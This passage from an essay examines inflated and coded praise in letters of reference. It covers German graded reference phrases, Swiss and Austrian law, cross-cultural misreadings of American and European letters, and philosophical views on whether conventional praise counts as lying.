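One remedy for inflation is to replace free prose with a form on which the writer ticks a rank. American emergency physicians published a standardised letter for residency applications in 1999, and other specialties have followed. Internal medicine issued guidelines for the letters that residency directors write, and *Confidence of Faculty in Writing Letters of Recommendation for Pediatric Fellowship Applicants* reports that readers now trust these letters more.

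Readers' trust doesn't prove that the letters have become more accurate, and ratings on the forms have inflated too. Pacana and colleagues studied the orthopaedic surgery form in 2021 and used their finding as the title, *More than one-third of Orthopaedic applicants are in the top 10%*. If orthopaedics attracts strong students, some of those applicants may well have stood out among all the students their writers had taught. Otherwise, writers are putting more than three times as many applicants in the top 10% as they should.

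Despite that result, the form may still be more useful than German grades. A tick that one applicant in ten received would give 3.3 bits of information, and one that a third of them received gives 1.6. A German grade of "good or better" gives 0.2. Like any scale, the form has a ceiling, and its writers have the same reasons to be generous, so the model predicts some crowding in the top box.

One advantage of a rank over an adjective is that it can be checked against the writer's past rankings. Nobody can show that a surgeon calls too many students "outstanding", but if she has put nine of her last twelve in the top tenth, a form that printed this record beside her new ranking would expose her. In Kartik's terms, this would raise the cost of lying, much as random audits do for taxpayers. It would work best on people who write many references.

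Forms also cause problems when every institution designs its own. Barron and colleagues complain that each doctoral programme in astronomy asks for rankings of different qualities on different scales, and that many professors who fill in the forms get little guidance on how committees read them. They say this "further muddies the water". A professor who doesn't know how generously her colleagues use a particular scale can't exaggerate by the usual amount even if she wants to, so readers who subtract that amount will misjudge her students.

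The portfolios that the astronomers prefer avoid this difficulty by relying less on opinion. A student would submit one or two pieces of work, such as a poster, some code or a recorded talk, and explain what he had contributed to each. An adviser would add perhaps 1,000 characters on whether that description is accurate, and committees would judge the work for themselves. Economists have separate models for senders who can withhold information but can't lie. When the two sides' interests differ widely, these models predict that senders reveal everything, whereas claims that senders can falsify without penalty convey nothing. Portfolios would bring applications somewhat closer to the case where senders can't lie, though students still need help with their projects, and the astronomers admit that the advisers' statements could develop the same biases as letters.

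German critics tend to recommend phoning referees. Kanning told impulse that calls to former managers or colleagues, which are common in the United States, predict suitability comparatively well, though the article gives no figure. The caller can ask about what the new job requires and follow up on vague answers. Claudia Cordt, a careers adviser, suggests two or three contacts and questions about particular events, such as how the applicant once settled a conflict with a customer. The gap between structured and unstructured interviews gives this advice some indirect support, if planned questions help as much with referees as with candidates.

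Cordt's summary is that a written reference is friendly and a phone call is honest. That may be true while calls are rare in Germany. The employee doesn't get a copy of what a manager says on the phone, so she has less reason to flatter him. But applicants choose whom a firm calls, as American students choose their letter writers, and if every firm called, applicants would learn to name the people most likely to praise them. A cautious employer may also refuse to answer questions, as many American companies do.

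German rules limit the remedy further. According to impulse, a firm that wants to be legally safe needs the applicant's explicit consent, preferably in writing. The applicant must know whom the firm will call and why, and may withdraw consent at any time. The caller may ask only what would be allowed in a job interview, which excludes family plans, religion and usually health. The former employer doesn't have to say anything, but whatever he says must be factual, truthful and fair, much as in a written reference. Calling an applicant's current employer is forbidden altogether, which would leave someone still in a first job with hardly anyone to name. Cordt suggests that a long-standing customer can also act as a contact, which might help there.

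## What outsiders misread

Someone who takes inflated praise literally overrates nearly everyone by about a grade. Outsiders also underrate applicants, because most of them know a different convention and apply it to a document that doesn't follow it. An American professor who is used to superlatives may mistake a sober European letter for a warning, and more experience with American letters will make her more confident in this misreading.

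### A middling German reference abroad

Suppose Mr D, the electrician whose employer graded him like a school pupil, applies for a job in Ohio with an English translation of his reference. The employer reads that he completed all his tasks "to our full satisfaction". Because "full" sounds like the maximum in English, she will probably take this as very high praise, but a German personnel manager would read it as a 3. She also doesn't know that most German references give a better grade than that. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) goes further and writes that almost every employee now gets at least a "good", however they performed, but it gives no figures, so this is only a practitioner's impression.

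The German guide *Arbeitszeugnis übersetzen* warns that a word-for-word translation would probably confuse readers in any other country. A confused employer might at least ask what a phrase means, but "to our full satisfaction" is ordinary English and gives her no reason to ask. "To our fullest satisfaction" sounds odd, so the best German references are the most likely to make her wonder about the translation.

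Some English explanations of the code are slightly wrong as well. In its guide to German references, the law firm Orrick says that "fullest satisfaction" means a very good performance and "full satisfaction" a good one. It leaves out "always", the word the dental receptionist went to the highest labour court to get. An employer who relied on this guide would read Mr D's reference as a 2, which is closer than the literal reading but still a grade too high.

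### Translating a grade of 2

The receptionist wanted the phrase "stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit", which stands for a grade of 2. A translator can translate the phrase literally, with or without a note, or replace it with the grade. The beliefs in the table are inferences about a typical American reader, not survey results.

| What the translator writes | What an American employer would probably believe |
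|---|---|
| "always to our full satisfaction" | The old employer never had cause for complaint, and a reference could hardly be better. |
| "good" | She did well, or, if the reader is used to inflated letters, not very well. |
| "fully meets requirements" | She did what the job demanded and no more. |
| "always to our full satisfaction", with a note that this is the customary phrase for "good", the second-best grade, and that most references give at least this grade | The old employer rated her as good, which is usual in Germany and doesn't set her apart. |

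The literal translation also hides the differences between applicants. If three Germans apply with references that say "always to our fullest satisfaction", "always to our full satisfaction" and "to our full satisfaction", an American sees the same compliment three times, while a German sees the grades 1, 2 and 3.

Giving the grade instead is harder than it looks. working@office's *Übersicht* (2025), a table of English phrases for German reference writers, matches the receptionist's phrase with "Fully meets requirements", which agrees with the German school definition of "good". But American programme directors tend to read "performed at expected level" as negative, and some distrust even "good".

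The same table gives "I was always extremely happy with John Smith's performance" as a model for a 2. An American would be unlikely to guess that this and "Fully meets requirements" mean the same grade. The sentence also expresses the rating as a feeling, although the judges had said that "satisfaction" in a reference does not describe one. For a 3, working@office suggests "Stan performed his tasks to our satisfaction". Translated back into German word for word, that sentence would give Stan a 4.

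In the Transblawg post *Zur vollsten Zufriedenheit*, a legal translator sees no alternative to a literal translation but thinks foreign recipients should be told about the code. This seems the best solution, since the reader then learns both what the employer wrote and what a German would conclude from it. The translator's note should explain only the sentence giving the overall rating, because its scale is settled. If the note also explained what the missing customers in Ms Lehmann's reference might mean, a foreign reader would mistake a guess for a fact.

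Applicants may not want such a note. A literal translation is accurate but flatters Mr D in Ohio, so the note would do him no good there. If he pays for the translation himself, the translator has to choose between pleasing him and informing the reader. According to Transblawg's *Arbeitszeugnis and translation* (2020), the blog's author was asked for such translations a few times while living in Germany and always refused.

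Having the employer write the reference in English may not solve the problem, because a German manager might simply write the German phrases in English. Orrick explains that employees are entitled only to a German text anyway, unless another language played a significant part in the job. Literal translation can also undersell a very good employee. A German careers article quoted in Transblawg's *Translating references/Übersetzung von Arbeitszeugnissen* points out that references in English are more like letters of recommendation, so a reader who expects a personal letter may find even a grade of 1 stiff and impersonal.

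### Employees who read their own references literally

German employees can misunderstand the code in their own references. In a comment on Transblawg's *The secret language of German references*, a reader who had worked for lawyers in Hamburg recalled having to draft their own reference in German and English, which the lawyers promised to sign. More than thirty years later, the blog's list of phrases showed the reader that the draft had been "deprecating". One blog comment is weak evidence, but the mistake is easy to make. In that list, "without fault" stands for a grade of 4 and "gave no occasion for complaint" for a 5, and a modest person could well choose either.

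Someone who takes "to our satisfaction" as a compliment has no reason to object to it, so they will keep enclosing the reference with applications and won't know why nobody replies. Employees who have heard of the code can instead mistake praise for criticism, as Mr K did with "come to know".

### The same language in Switzerland and Austria

Personnel managers in Switzerland and Austria recognise many of the phrases used in German references, but the rules behind them differ. The Swiss handbook *Streitpunkt Arbeitszeugnis* (Müller and Thalmann, 2016) describes the Swiss principle as "truth before benevolence" and German practice as the reverse.

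Swiss and German references differ more in practice than in law, since the handbook acknowledges that German courts also put truth first. Swiss judges once made a bank pay 150,000 francs for giving an embezzler a good reference, and German judges ruled similarly in 1979. Müller and Thalmann consider Swiss references to be of above-average quality, but give no figures on whether Swiss grades are less inflated than German ones. They report that Swiss employees sue over references very often and German employees fairly often. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of inflation, Swiss employers would probably be at least as generous as German ones.

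Germany and Switzerland also start from different grades. Swiss courts presume good performance, according to *Arbeitszeugnis anpassen*, an article in the consumer magazine Beobachter. The employee has to prove that it was very good, and the employer that it was poor. If neither side can prove anything, the Swiss worker's performance counts as good, whereas a German's counts only as a 3. The Swiss courts may not mean exactly the German school grade by "good", but a German reader could easily assume that a Swiss worker had to earn a rating that was only the default.

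The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil vom 29. Februar 2024* (2024), a decision of the Swiss Federal Administrative Court, concerns a manager at the Swiss Federal Archives. He received an interim reference when his boss changed and a weaker final one after he resigned, in which his "outstanding" specialist knowledge had become "sound". The court held that employees have a right to a true reference, not a good one, and that the next employer's interest in reliable information outranks the employee's interest in praise. But an employer who departs from an interim reference must prove what got worse. Beobachter reports that the archives couldn't, and had to restore the stronger wording.

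Swiss employers sometimes criticise people openly in references. One wrote that a team leader's ideas had been very useful, but that it would have liked him to carry them out with more patience and care. A court had the sentence removed because the employer had reprimanded him only once and he had taken it to heart. So the judges objected to a harsh remark about a small matter, not to criticism as such. According to the business magazine impulse, criticism is hardly possible in a German reference, so a German reader who found such a sentence in a Swiss one would probably suspect something much worse than impatience.

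Austrian law restricts unfavourable remarks far more than German law does. Employers only have to state the job and how long it lasted, and they may not write anything that would make it harder for the employee to find new work. In *TE OGH 2008/12/17 9ObA164/08w* (2008), Austria's Supreme Court applied this ban to the satisfaction scale. A company had dismissed Kristina H. without notice and then written that she had completed all her tasks "zur vollen Zufriedenheit" (to full satisfaction). She sued for a simple reference instead.

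The lower courts held that a reader might take the phrase as disparaging, because the employer could have written "zur vollsten Zufriedenheit" (to the fullest satisfaction). The company replied that "fullest" was bad grammar and that the judges had relied on secret codes from uncontrolled internet sources. The Supreme Court let the decision stand, reasoning that employers do use "fullest" and may not include any judgement that isn't clearly favourable. It added that the sentence was untrue, since the company had rightly dismissed her for persistently neglecting her duties. The sentence therefore broke one Austrian rule because it wasn't favourable enough and another because it was more favourable than the truth, and Ms H. got her simple reference.

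A German employer with good evidence could have given her a 5. An Austrian employer can't lawfully give a poor worker any grade, because a low one would harm her and a high one would be false. Austrian readers should therefore learn little from how warm the praise is, and more from whether there is any. Müller and Thalmann write that Austrian references normally include an appraisal, although the law doesn't require one. A reader who knows this may wonder about an applicant who has only a simple reference, but the employer may just have chosen to write no more than the law requires.

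Readers trained to notice gaps can also misjudge documents from countries without such a code. According to Müller and Thalmann, a French employer has to state only the dates and the kind of work, so a German looking for telling omissions would find nothing but omissions. English references may list how many days the employee was absent in the last year. A German reader could take that figure for a serious warning, because employers in Germany normally may not mention sick leave.

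### Restrained letters in America

In 2015 a philosopher at a large European university sought advice on the American philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Letters for students applying to US programs*). The philosopher had recommended a master's student, one of the best in a strong group, to American doctoral programmes, and had rated the student in the top 10–25% for most qualities and the top 1% for one or two. An American colleague then explained that any rating outside the top 5% would probably ruin the student's chances.

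Several people who replied agreed, and one wrote that a rating of 10–25% "might be taken as a coded dis-recommendation". Another explained that hurried committees assume the writer knows the custom, so they take a modest rating as deliberate. Readers of the letter about Grice's Mr X reason in the same way. But Mr X's teacher knew that the reader would expect more, whereas the European philosopher didn't know that "top 25%" was an insult.

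The percentages in American letters are also hard to take literally. A philosopher at Texas Tech University pointed out that he taught about ten master's students a year, so he could honestly put only one in the top 5% every two years. Yet he thought several each year belonged in good doctoral programmes. He also admitted that he had once moved a student who came third in a class of twelve from the top 25% to the top 10%, because he knew the truth might count against the student.

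A letter's wording can mislead readers from another country. In *Interpreting Reference Letters* (Occam's Typewriter, 2012), Steve Caplan, a biochemist in Nebraska who had read thousands of letters, imagines one from Israel or Europe about a student who is outstanding at the bench "but needs some guidance conceptually". An American reader would conclude that the student can't plan an experiment, but the writer may only have meant that the student does better with some discussion and isn't fully independent yet. Caplan worries most about students whose supervisor has just moved from Europe to America and hasn't yet learned how strong a letter needs to be there.

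Linguists have compared such letters, though mostly in small numbers. Kristen Precht's 1998 study covered 39: ten by Americans, ten by Britons, nine by Germans and ten by Eastern Europeans. *Reference letters revisited* (Chapnick, 2006), an advice article for Canadian academics, cites Precht's observation that American readers tend to take a list of flaws as a vote of no confidence. They also respond well to long letters with personal stories. British and German letters are more factual, which can make them seem abrupt to North Americans. Chapnick reasonably calls these remarks anecdotal, because nine letters are weak evidence of how Germans in general write, and no collection of letters can show how committees read them.

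Liu's *Intercultural Communication in Letters of Recommendation* (2007) used Precht's analysis of how letters are structured to compare two letters to an American master's programme for English teachers, and asked readers about them. A native speaker of English wrote one and a Chinese professor wrote the other. The programme had rejected both candidates. The native speaker had explained the grading and placed the student in the top tenth of a class of 60, but an American professor who read the letter commented that "it sounds like the person is not outstanding, just good". Liu suggests that the writer may have been honest.

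The Chinese letter reported three A's without explaining the grading, then praised the student's lute playing, her work for the orchestra and her talent for designing posters. Liu explains that people in China expect outstanding students to excel outside the classroom too, so this praise was relevant. One of the American professors wondered what music and art had to do with the programme. A more suspicious reader could have read the letter like the one about Mr X and concluded that the writer praised the lute because there was nothing good to report about the teaching. The study covers only two letters, so it can't show how often such misreadings happen, but the professors' comments show how they happen.

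*A Cross-Cultural Analysis of the Structure and Content of Letters of Reference* (Bouton, 1995) used a larger sample of 65 letters by American referees and 65 by referees from five Asian cultures. The letters had much in common but differed in structure, content and implicature. A reader used to one convention is most likely to misread the implicature, and practice may not correct this quickly. Bouton's 1994 article on conversational implicature in a second language is subtitled "Learned slowly when not deliberately taught".

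Some American readers do adjust. When a European mathematician asked on Academia Stack Exchange (2015) whether an understated letter would ruin an application for a research post, both answers were reassuring. One respondent said that committees know about European letters and can compare a well-known writer's letter with earlier ones, but conceded that an unknown writer is more of a problem. This is compatible with the gloomier replies on Leiter Reports, because a mathematician hiring a researcher may know the referee's work, whereas someone sorting hundreds of doctoral applications by a ticked box probably doesn't know the referee. Even a reader who knows that Europeans understate has to guess how much a particular referee does.

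### American superlatives in Europe

Caplan also describes the reverse case, in which a European scientist reads that an American applicant is overwhelmingly outstanding in every category mentioned, and doesn't notice that communication skills aren't among them. To Caplan, as an American reader, that omission might be the most important thing in the letter. A commenter on his post, who had moved from Britain to Canada, had seen references that made candidates sound like a cross between Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and the Dalai Lama. Some of these candidates then gave mediocre talks and couldn't answer basic questions about their own projects.

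Other European readers don't believe the praise. *The Role of Criticism*, another chapter of Penn State's teaching material, describes a Duke University professor who called a student "outstanding" in a letter to a British university. The search committee phoned to ask whether the letter was forged. Chapnick, summarising Precht, reports that British committees seem to find referees more credible when they mention a fault, which would explain the call. The suspicion could easily have been unfair to the student, who may really have been outstanding.

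So an American writing to Britain would do well to include a modest criticism, and a Briton writing to America would do well to leave it out. Some people doubt that readers can adjust for this difference themselves. A commenter in Germany told Caplan that the professor running a search there had advised against asking for references at all, because she could never work out what the writers meant. An American working in Britain was more hopeful. She first asks herself whether a letter is American or European, and phones the referee whenever she is serious about a candidate. But she pointed out that the call doesn't help applicants whose restrained European letters have already ruled them out.

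## Whether praise by convention deceives

The employer in Ohio who thinks Mr D is an outstanding electrician is mistaken, and so is the American committee that reads a European's "top 25%" as a warning. Whether anyone deceived them depends on what the writers meant and what they count as having said, and philosophers disagree about both. Most of the arguments are about politeness, bargaining and testimony in court, but they apply to references with little adjustment.

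### Kant's obedient servant

Immanuel Kant condemned lying more strictly than almost any other philosopher, but in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he asked whether an untruth told out of mere politeness is a lie. His example was "your obedient servant" at the end of a letter, and he remarked that it deceives no one. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) reprints this question along with the other difficult questions Kant added to his discussions of particular duties.

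A defender of coded praise can argue that references work like letters signed "your obedient servant", which nobody reads as an offer of service. Personnel managers likewise know the convention, so they don't take "to our satisfaction" to mean that the employer was pleased.

The comparison with "your obedient servant" suits some kinds of praise better than others. People signed letters this way whatever they thought of the recipient, so the recipient learned nothing from the phrase. Some American praise may have reached that stage. A teacher who writes many letters suggests in a blog post, *lying and letters of recommendation* (2009), that arguably no one expects them to do much more than give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If so, readers learn almost nothing from "outstanding" in a letter that is already favourable. But a German manager who writes "to our satisfaction" expects readers to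 act on the phrase. If writing it is honest, that is because it conveys something true, and Kant's remark about an empty formula doesn't show that it does.

Kant's next question is closer to the situation of someone writing a reference. An author asks a reader how he likes the author's work and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. May the reader say what the author expects? Kant gives no answer. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) thinks this is significant, because Kant would surely have given one if he had been convinced that the reader must not mislead the author. Ramsauer thinks the question illustrates temptation, in which people talk themselves out of a duty because their wish to avoid an uncomfortable moment seems reasonable. On that reading, Kant's silence doesn't imply that the reader may mislead the author. Ramsauer's explanation fits better with Kant's view that ordinary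 people can tell right from wrong without a theory, though nobody can be sure what Kant meant by a question he left open.

Even on Pogge's more lenient reading, references seem to fall outside the exception for politeness. He points out that "politeness" doesn't cover what people say when they also stand to gain, or what a teacher tells her own student, because that ought to help the student develop. A manager who raises a grade to avoid a lawsuit stands to gain, and a German reference is also supposed to show the employee how the employer rated the work.

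Kant's last example concerns a servant whose master orders him to say "not at home" to a certain visitor. The servant obeys, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime that a guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant holds the servant guilty too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses almost the same sentence as an example of an untruth that is not a lie. A servant tells an unwelcome visitor that Madam is not at home, meaning only that it would be inconvenient for her to see him. The entry treats this as speaking in code, provided the servant believes the visitor understands it that way. The two cases differ in what the servant expects the visitor to understand.

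A polite phrase can also hide something from the person it addresses. Kant promised King Frederick William II, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", to abstain from public statements on religion. When the king died, Kant considered himself free again and explained that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would end with the king's life. Sorensen and Proops discuss the episode under the heading of lying promises in *Kant and the King*. The king had no more reason to read a formula of respect as a time limit than a German employee has to read a friendly sentence as a warning.

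### What a phrase says to people who know it

A defender of the satisfaction scale has to explain how a phrase can acquire a meaning other than its literal one. The American philosopher David Lewis thought words get their meanings from conventions among the people who use them. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler sets out a simplified version with two conventions. Under Truthfulness, speakers assert a sentence only if they believe the proposition it conventionally means. Under Trust, listeners come to believe that proposition unless they have some other reason not to. Nobody has to decree these conventions, because each person has a reason to follow them as long as most others do.

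German employers who know the scale generally write "to our full satisfaction" only if they believe the employee's work deserved a 3, and personnel managers who read the phrase generally come to believe the same. Among these people, the phrase therefore means that the work deserved a 3, and an employer who writes it about a middling clerk has told the truth. An outsider might misunderstand it, as an English tourist might misunderstand the word *Gift* on a German bottle. *Gift* means "poison," and the chemist who printed it hasn't said anything false.

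This argument works only for people who share the convention. To other German speakers, "full satisfaction" still means that somebody was fully satisfied. A reference reaches both people who know the convention and people who don't, and the employee is its first reader. Lewis's account explains what the phrase means within each group but doesn't settle which group the writer is addressing. German judges settled that for legal purposes by reading references as a knowledgeable employer would.

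Whether praise deceives also depends on why readers discount it. The staff council in Dresden treats a "good" in a reference as satisfactory. Perhaps the phrase for that grade has come to mean average work, and managers who use it for average workers are telling the truth. Or perhaps it still means good work and readers have stopped believing it, as Trust allows when they have a reason. In that case, the managers are lying to people who expect it. Readers would subtract a grade either way, so the discount alone can't show which explanation is right.

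Berstler's account of bald-faced lies, which everyone present can see through, suggests a way to find out. A bank robber who denies the robbery to people who know he did it will go on contradicting anyone who says he did. He takes his claim seriously for the purposes of the conversation, so it counts as an assertion and therefore as a lie. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he isn't asserting that she is at the centre of the solar system, because he could readily agree a moment later that she isn't.

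Like the robber, a German employer who has given a 2 can't tell a court that everyone gets a 2 and that he meant nothing by it, since the judges in the receptionist's case called such grades untrue. In 1972 the federal court held an employer to its praise when the employer later wanted the employee to pay for missing stock. American professors seem freer to disown their praise. Penn State's *The Paradox of Praise* describes selectors who phone or e-mail the writer of a letter to get the "real information". A professor who readily tells such a caller that her "outstanding" student is about average is treating the letter like Romeo's line, as something she didn't assert. If the question would embarrass her, she probably meant the word as an assertion.

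Berstler uses the same conventions to argue that lying is unfair in a way that misleading is not. Everyone benefits from a language in which people mostly assert what they believe. A liar takes that benefit without contributing, like a colleague who eats the snacks at the department's weekly tea but never brings any. The tea will continue without his snacks, so the unfairness doesn't depend on any damage.

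Berstler's principle of fairness has an odd result when applied to inflated letters. If "good" has come to mean "mediocre" among American letter writers, a newcomer who calls a good student "good" unknowingly departs from the convention, while a colleague who calls the same student "excellent" does her fair share. However, the principle applies only to just practices, and there is a well-known argument that inflated praise is unjust.

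### Bok's case against inflated letters

According to Penn State's *Grade Inflation and Letters of Recommendation*, the philosopher Sissela Bok writes in *Lying* (1978) that people usually justify inflated letters by reasoning that they help someone, injure nobody in particular and balance out the inflation in many other letters. Bok argues instead that inflated letters do some harm to everyone involved.

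The custom most clearly harms applicants whose referees are candid or don't know it, such as the European philosopher's master's student. It also harms readers who don't know it, because they choose people based on praise that meant less than they thought. A professor can easily overlook the harm to other applicants, because she sees how pleased her student is but never meets the one who came next on the list.

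WWURA's *Lying* outlines Bok's more general argument that human relations depend on trust in some degree of truthfulness, and that liars are free riders who want the benefits of lying without the risk of being lied to. Employers are particularly open to this charge because they both write and read references. A manager who gives an average clerk a 2 may also be reading applications and hoping that other managers haven't done the same.

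Salon (1998) argued that readers have become savvier as praise has grown. Guttentag, an admissions reader, told the magazine that after 10,000 letters one gets a sense of whether a student is really outstanding or the teacher is just indulging in puffery. Bok, also quoted in the article, agreed that the more people try to get around the truth, the more those who need it will try to find it out. But this hardly defends the practice, since the owner of a small firm will never read 10,000 letters, and when Pianello and colleagues tested experienced directors, three of nine mistook a warning for a compliment.

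A better reply to Bok is that a candid letter misinforms people too. According to Penn State, most evaluators feel they would harm their own students by refusing to exaggerate when everyone else does. A teacher whose question appears in *Difficult Moral Questions* refuses to write for very poor students and avoids outright lies, but finds the language of letters so debased that it is hard to know what counts as lying. The teacher also fears that too much caution might spoil a good student's chances.

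This reply is right, but only up to a point. Where writers customarily add a star, a candid rating misinforms readers who know the custom, and an inflated one misinforms readers who don't. The inflated rating therefore misinforms fewer people whenever more than half of its readers know the custom. Most readers probably do when one American medical school writes to another, but probably don't when a German reference goes abroad.

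Counting misinformed readers leaves out whom the mistake harms. The candid rating deprives the worker of a chance he deserved, while the inflated one harms the outside employer who hires him and any applicant he displaces. A manager who knows and likes her worker will more easily accept harm to strangers, which is the bias Bok worried about.

The reply also justifies less than people who use it tend to assume. It supports adding only the customary amount of praise, and only if the writer knows what that amount is. It doesn't justify any added praise if the writer can prevent the misunderstanding by other means. She could write that she has taught 120 students in this course and would rank this one about thirtieth. Readers discount ranks too, so she might have to add that she means the figure literally. But an inflater could add the same sentence, and a committee with 300 files has no time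 to check. The added sentence will probably work for a writer with an established reputation, but not for one the committee has never heard of. For the unknown writer, the practical remedy is a reform that binds everyone, such as a form that prints each writer's past rankings.

### What a writer guarantees

Bok defines a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, so by her definition a writer who doesn't intend to deceive doesn't lie. The American philosopher Thomas Carson's definition requires a guarantee of truth instead of an intention to deceive. To warrant a statement is to promise, explicitly or implicitly, that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his first definition, someone lies if she makes a false statement that she doesn't believe, in a context where she warrants its truth, and she doesn't believe that she isn't warranting it.

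Carson applies this to two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they can pay. Each knows that the other does this and that the other knows it too. When one of them says "that is the highest I can go", he isn't guaranteeing that it's true, so he isn't lying.

A professor who calls a middling student outstanding might claim that she isn't guaranteeing the literal truth of the word, because her reader expects inflated praise. This is fairly plausible for adjectives if she and her reader both have years of experience with such letters. It is much less plausible for facts, such as how long she supervised the student. It is not plausible for German references, because the law requires them to be true and lets employees sue over a single word. A German employer who says that nobody takes the grades at face value is in effect denying a guarantee that the law makes him give.

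Carson objects to a rival definition of lying because it would imply that a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who distrust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. For references, this would mean that fewer managers are lying as exaggeration becomes more common and better known to readers. Roy Sorensen avoids the problem by defining lying as asserting what one doesn't believe. He counts a negotiator's false claim as a bald-faced lie even if it helps buyer and seller to coordinate. The manager in Kartik's model, who adds a star so that readers will end up with the right opinion, would also be telling a bald-faced lie.

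Carson cares less about whether something is a lie than about whether it does harm. According to James Mahon's review of his 2010 book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson defends a strong moral presumption against harmful lying and deception. He also relies on a version of the Golden Rule, under which someone who thinks it permissible to treat others in a certain way can't consistently object to the same treatment in similar circumstances. A manager who gives undeserved 2s would therefore have to be content to hire people based on such grades. Some managers may honestly be content with that, especially if they ignore references anyway.

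The British philosopher Jennifer Saul also holds that lying requires a warrant, but on her account the speaker must believe she is in a warranting context. She does not count metaphor, irony or hyperbole as lying. She discusses people in a totalitarian state who must praise the government, although neither they nor their listeners believe the praise, and finds it unclear whether their words come with a guarantee. Reference writers have a weaker excuse, because an American professor can decline to write and a German employer may lawfully give average work a 3.

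Hyperbole can be hard to identify. Penn State's *The Paradox of Praise* quotes a professor who says that since about 1953 a Nobel laureate in economics has called each student he recommended the best he ever had. The praise could be true every time only if each student was better than all the earlier ones. For ten students in random order, the chance of that is 1 in 3,628,800. If the habit is as well known as the professor says, economists will read the sentence as hyperbole, and Saul's exemption may cover it. A university administrator who sees only one of the letters will take it as a ranking, and she cannot discover her mistake from the text.

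*Just go ahead and lie* (2012) makes Saul's most important argument for references, that misleading someone with a true sentence is morally no better than lying. She means this other things being equal, and allows exceptions in very special contexts. Most people, including most philosophers, disagree with her. Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a review of her book on the subject, gives the witness box as an example of an exception. It may make sense there because a lawyer can ask the witness another question. Someone who has only a letter would have to phone the writer to do that.

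If Saul is right, the manager whose salesman beat his targets in only one year acts no better by mentioning that year and hoping readers will assume the rest than he would by lying. Berstler disagrees because the manager, unlike a liar, has kept to the convention of Truthfulness. Webber also disagrees, arguing in *Liar!* (2013) that lying and misleading damage a speaker's credibility in different ways and that lying deserves stronger condemnation. *Better lie!* argues that lying is generally *better* than misleading because the misleader exploits a greater trust. The liar needs the reader only to accept what he says, whereas the misleader needs her to cooperate by working out what he must have meant.

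That last argument is stronger for references than for ordinary conversation. Readers of references are supposed to look for what the writer left unsaid, and a writer who misleads them exploits this skill. Berstler's argument has less force here because it concerns what a speaker owes to everyone who uses the language. It doesn't show that a reader is better off drawing a false conclusion from true sentences than from false ones.

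What a remark conveys can depend on the listener, as one of Berstler's examples shows. A supervisor who hates his student John spots a devastating error in John's paper, wants him to embarrass himself by presenting it, and tells him only that he raised such important questions. John hears praise, but a colleague who overheard might notice that the supervisor hadn't mentioned the answers. Pogge lists "solid" among the words that a vain author will mistake for a compliment, and Berlacher lists it among the phrases that warn a residency director about a weak trainee.

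### Four cases

The table applies these arguments to four kinds of reference. The entries for Carson and Saul are inferences from their definitions, since neither source describes them as discussing such documents.

| Case | Who ends up with a false belief | Is it a lie for Carson and Saul? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate grade in coded words, read by insiders | Nobody | No |
| A grade raised by one because everyone raises it | Outsiders, and insiders near the top of the scale | Only if the writer still guarantees the grade |
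| An omission that hides serious misconduct | Everyone who relies on the reference | Not by itself, but it can be deception |
| An accurate coded reference that the writer knows will go to an outsider | The outsider | Only if the words are false as the outsider understands them |

Almost everyone can accept an accurate grade in coded words. Even Bok's definition doesn't make it a lie, because the writer doesn't intend to deceive. The exceptions are thinkers such as Augustine and Aquinas, who count any untruthful statement as a lie, even a joke. They might object to an employer who writes "by and large to our satisfaction" about work that he found deficient. But the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a common definition on which a speaker states something by using an expression in one of its standard senses in a language. Grading is now a standard use of this phrase, so on that definition the employer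 is stating the low grade he means.

A reference that tells future employers the truth can still mislead the employee. An American letter is addressed to particular readers, and an applicant who has waived the right to see it isn't one of them. A German reference is addressed to nobody in particular, so its audience can include the employee, and on the traditional definition of lying one can lie to a general audience. If the owner of a firm gives a clerk a reference coded as a 4, knowing that she will take it for a compliment, he has told future employers the truth but left her with a false belief about her own work. He deceives her if he wants her to have that belief, for instance so that she won't complain, but he is only careless if he hasn't thought about it.

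The theories disagree about whether raising a grade is lying. Suppose every writer adds one grade, every reader subtracts it, and both sides know this. Carson's negotiators are in that position, so he and Saul can say that no writer lies, while Sorensen would say that they all do. Bok would consider the people outside the arrangement, and she is right to, whether or not the practice counts as lying.

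The pure version hardly exists, though. German managers raise many grades, but some employees have earned their 2, and a reader can't tell which ones. If she subtracts a grade from every reference, she underrates those employees, and if she subtracts nothing, she overrates the rest. A manager who raises a grade therefore can't say that readers will correct for it. He can say only that they will be suspicious, and being suspected doesn't make a liar honest. So the German judges' position, that the grade is untrue, is stronger than Carson's example at first suggests. It is less clear that the adjectives in American letters deceive, because so few readers take them at face value.

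Convention does not excuse hiding serious misconduct. When nobody expects the information, as in the Californian case of the vice principal, readers who know the convention learn no more than other readers do.

Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there are no lies of omission on the traditional definition, but silence can be a lie if both sides treat it as a signal. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a Californian court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer, which made him guilty of perjury. By this reasoning, a German employer who deliberately leaves "honest" out of an honest cashier's reference could be lying without writing a false word. Berstler also concludes that people can lie non-linguistically. The vice principal's referees could not have lied by silence, because no custom gave their silence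 a meaning. But any of them who had doubts and still recommended him "without reservation" made a false statement and explicitly guaranteed it.

Carson holds that withholding information can amount to deception if there is a clear expectation or a professional duty to provide it, as when a tax adviser doesn't tell a client about an exemption. Mahon objects that an expectation doesn't prove an intention. An official who leaves out accusations because he fears a defamation suit may not want the next school to believe anything in particular. The objection seems sound about the word "deception", but it does little to excuse the official. Carson's presumption covers harm, Saul denies that misleading is any better than lying, and the servant in Kant's example is to blame for a crime he didn't foresee.

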